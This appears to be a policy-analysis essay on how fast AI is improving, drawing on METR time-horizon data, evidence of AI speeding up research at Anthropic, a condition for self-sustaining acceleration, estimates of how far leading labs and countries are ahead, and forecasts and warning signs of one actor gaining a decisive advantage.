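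### When a later chance is worth having

Each generation gives a minority another chance to find a protector, but also another risk of having none. Suppose that in each generation, each of five powers has an independent 20 percent chance of protecting the religious community. Over ten generations, the community is almost certain to have a sponsor at some point, but the chance that it has one in every generation is only about 2 percent. Having several powers therefore helps greatly if the community can survive a generation without protection, or if a guarantee outlasts the government that gave it, but much less if a single hostile generation can destroy the community or take its share for good.

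Secure property and votes do the most to make a gain last. If courts uphold a community's ownership of land or shares in AI companies, it can pay for what it needs when it has no sponsor, and votes give politicians a reason to respect that ownership. Both have to survive after the community stops being economically useful, so it matters whether the courts and elections were reliable before automation. Freedom to move lets the community turn to whichever sponsor exists at the time, provided it can take its property with it.

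Minorities that hope to gain more than they have now also need something left to divide. Someone who wants a few star systems can still get them from a power that has claimed too many to care, but someone who wants half of all galaxies needs a rule for unclaimed ones before the main expansion begins. Those who care about others' suffering have the most to lose from extortion, so they might reasonably accept a smaller share in return for a law against threats, which the great powers would enforce on one another.

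A small country with something its rivals need can expect many chances while the rivalry is close. The religious community can expect them if its rights hold. The unrepresented have chances only if people with property and votes choose to use some of their influence on their behalf, and the unrepresented can't rebuild that support themselves if it disappears.

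## What does the evidence show about speed and concentration so far?

Researchers have published estimates of how fast AI is improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI itself. It is harder to estimate how far ahead the front-runner is and how quickly others copy it, because companies rarely disclose how good their unreleased models are or what makes them good.

### How long a task can AI complete?

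The most widely quoted measure of speed is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled professionals take, that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It has the AI system attempt each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time at about a third, fails every time at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

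An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day's work in every job. The people METR pays know little about the project, much like new hires, and each task has a clear result that a computer can check. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. But METR has been running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. In July, Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that horizons seemed to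 be growing faster than exponentially, as *AI 2027* had predicted, but that the saturated tasks made it hard to tell.

Estimates of horizons below 16 hours are also rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, a gap of nearly eight months of progress at four-month doublings. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. So METR's chart is much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how good it is.

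The doubling time of AI time horizons can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time since then could therefore reflect faster improvement in AI ability.

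*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the post's title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that progress continued exponentially on some of the tasks a computer can check, but that models were much weaker on work that needed judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

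An intelligence explosion requires AI with the judgment to choose which research to do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that this judgment is improving. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But choosing well between existing options may be much easier than devising a useful test from scratch.

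### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR's researchers examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The main finding, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

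METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

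In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that the old pace may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change.

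Other measures of the speed-up are much larger. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company whose engineers each work 12 times as fast might still improve its models only twice as fast, because it has to wait for experiments to finish and for someone to decide what to try next.

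Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's text and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team, and notes that the nonprofit takes donations but no payment from AI companies, which do give it access to their models. METR's conclusions seem credible to me mainly because a neutral group with unusual access reached them, but the public has to trust its judgment.

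Estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes unreleased models. Most of the increase may therefore come from better data rather than from a change in the speed-up itself within a few weeks.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of its findings, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

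The strongest sceptical case is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses OpenAI data to compare forecasts with what AI does on real research tasks inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that test designers favour tasks with clear answers because a computer can score them, and that AI does best on such tasks.

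Naam and METR could both be right. They studied different companies, and Anthropic's score on an index of clean tasks may be rising twice as fast while progress on messy work lags. A lead in messy work would matter more to anyone trying to build factories or run a government, so Naam's evidence counts against a quick decisive advantage. It is less relevant to whether AI can improve the algorithms behind the next AI, where a test score may be a reasonable guide.

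### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Speeding up research is not the same as starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress in AI without any further growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. Their condition, in its simplest form, is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

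The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency ($g_A$) with the growth of research effort ($g_R$). The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. The third is how many points the index gains as efficiency improves. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the third term is about 6.5 when growth is measured in natural logarithms.

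Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, so the first term is 1. The condition then holds if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and by the end of that period its engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is probably an overestimate, but even if it is correct, the gain is only about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

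That conclusion depends a lot on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. In the table, research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed per index point | Does 9 percent suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
| 3-fold | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

The tenfold figure is the most recent estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, and it covers the whole process of building a model. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started below 1 percent, so it may still be modest.

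The condition can also be applied to newer polls at Anthropic, in which staff rated the best internal model twice as helpful as Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had also doubled, the gain would exceed 15 percent a point as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. But total research effort also depends on compute for experiments, so it surely rose by less. The polls are therefore at most a hint that the feedback has strengthened since Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate in September.

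Several things could still stop rapid AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms may need ever more training compute to show their value, and that AI systems may quickly use up the easy improvements. Good data may run short. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in its current view.

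An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving quickly in software and mathematics, where it can check its own work, and slowly elsewhere. A leader might then find flaws in its rivals' computer systems long before it could outproduce them. That would make the sabotage Kokotajlo expects from a leader more plausible, but the industrial lead that would have to follow less plausible.

### How far ahead is the leader?

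In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate compares models that the public can test, but companies also have models that nobody else can use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one in July, a second in August or September and a third in September or October, and had released none of them when METR published. Anyone who relied on the company's public models was therefore at least three months behind its own researchers. Rival laboratories may have secret models too, so this lag does not measure the gap between companies.

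The first row of the table comes from the formula $2^{L/D}$, using these leads and a doubling time of four months. The other rows use the speeds in a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden for Forethought. They thought that if AI fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

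| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month doublings | 4 months | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Three years in one | 40 days | 4.8 | 38 |
| Ten years in one | 12 days | 180 | about 185,000 |

Only the first row rests on measurements. A model with 3.4 times the horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 3.4 times as long, but that does not make it 3.4 times as powerful economically or militarily. A country that is behind can also still use its weaker models, sometimes in large numbers.

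The lower rows assume that the lead stays the same length when progress speeds up, but Kokotajlo's correction casts doubt on that assumption. Existing measurements don't settle whether copying would speed up too, because no company has yet gone through such a speedup.

The size of a lead also depends on whether rivals accelerate too. Suppose a leader three months ahead doubles its pace for a year while its rival's pace stays the same. The leader is then 15 months of old-pace progress ahead, or about 13 times as capable. If the rival also doubles its pace, the leader remains 1.7 times as capable, and its lead in calendar time shrinks to six weeks. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, leaves open whether Anthropic is pulling away or has partly been catching up with companies that were ahead of it.

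Diffusion is harder to observe directly, but Anthropic's redactions offer a clue. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." His worry suggests that part of Anthropic's lead consists of ideas that rivals could copy quickly if they learned them, and that secrecy helps protect that lead. Kokotajlo similarly thinks China's progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If he is right, China's lag depends partly on how much American companies publish and sell.

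Computing power is much harder to copy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. They cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. A company with few chips can copy a finished method but cannot test as many new ones. The world's total stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, so a company with half as many chips as its rival is about seven months behind in hardware if both grow at that rate.

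AI companies can use revenue to buy chips, and their revenue is growing unevenly. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the faster one would have about 74 percent of their joint revenue after one year and 89 percent after two.

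Growth like that cannot continue for long. At that rate Anthropic would reach \$10 trillion a year in two years, which Kokotajlo doesn't expect. He puts the value of automating the whole economy at roughly \$40 trillion a year. But the leader wouldn't need many years of such growth to buy a lasting hardware advantage. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, which gives it another source of money for chips. These figures are for companies, and a lead within the United States doesn't by itself put one country ahead of the others. It matters more for who might gain influence over the American government.

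### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of speed differ partly because they describe different events. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and expects Claude to lead most of it by mid-2027, with full automation plausibly close by the end of that year. All three forecast when AI could do the research, not how fast progress would be afterwards.

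METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, comes closer to addressing an abrupt transition. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent. These figures are the probabilities a typical participant assigned, not the share of participants who expected an abrupt transition. Even a tripled growth rate would be far less abrupt than a transition that lasted only days or months.

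Events since then suggest that these forecasts were probably too low. Epoch's index has risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If that still holds, Anthropic's doubled pace on its version of the index puts the company halfway from the old rate to the tripled one, only 14 months after the forecasters answered. The speed may also have surprised experts more than the direction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. But METR's finding covers one company and mostly tidy tasks, and a forecaster who shares Naam's doubts would say it exaggerates.

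Kokotajlo gives even odds of full automation by the end of 2028. Multiplying those odds by Davidson and Houlden's estimates gives about a 30 percent chance that automation arrives by then and compresses three years of progress into one, and about a 10 percent chance that it compresses ten years into one. This calculation is crude, because the numbers come from different people and Kokotajlo's date is much earlier than many others expect. But it shows why someone who thinks automation is close could still consider the most extreme transition unlikely.

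### What to watch

Sytsma advises governments to ask which feedbacks are active and whether the contest is moving from convergence to divergence, instead of waiting for AI to pass a particular milestone. The RAND report's suggested indicators are how fast companies deploy AI, how heavily they invest in hardware, and how much they learn from deployment that improves their models. A rising share of the world's chips held by whoever has the best models would be an especially bad sign, because it would mean the leader was turning income into hardware faster than its hardware lead was eroding.

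The clearest sign of an approaching decisive advantage would be one laboratory accelerating while the others did not. Outsiders could check this only if METR or a similar group got the same access at several companies, including to unreleased models, and compared them on the same index. A growing gap between a company's internal and public models would be another sign. If that gap grew from three months to a year, countries that rely on public models could fall behind without anyone noticing.

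One sign that research was becoming self-sustaining would be AI systems making important discoveries by themselves. Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists people for now, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If METR's staff found an AI-designed test useful for the first time, that would be a more modest sign that AI judgment is improving too.

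Other developments would suggest that several powers will remain. Rivals might match each new model within a few months even as progress accelerates, which would mean that copying is speeding up along with invention. Companies might publish more about their methods. Test scores might keep rising while AI's ability to do real work grows slowly, as Naam thinks is already happening. Or each improvement might require so much more compute that the acceleration fades.

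Governments would have to notice these signs in time. Sytsma warns that the window for responding may be shorter than an ordinary policy cycle. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At the rate it found, the company made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about five months at its old pace.
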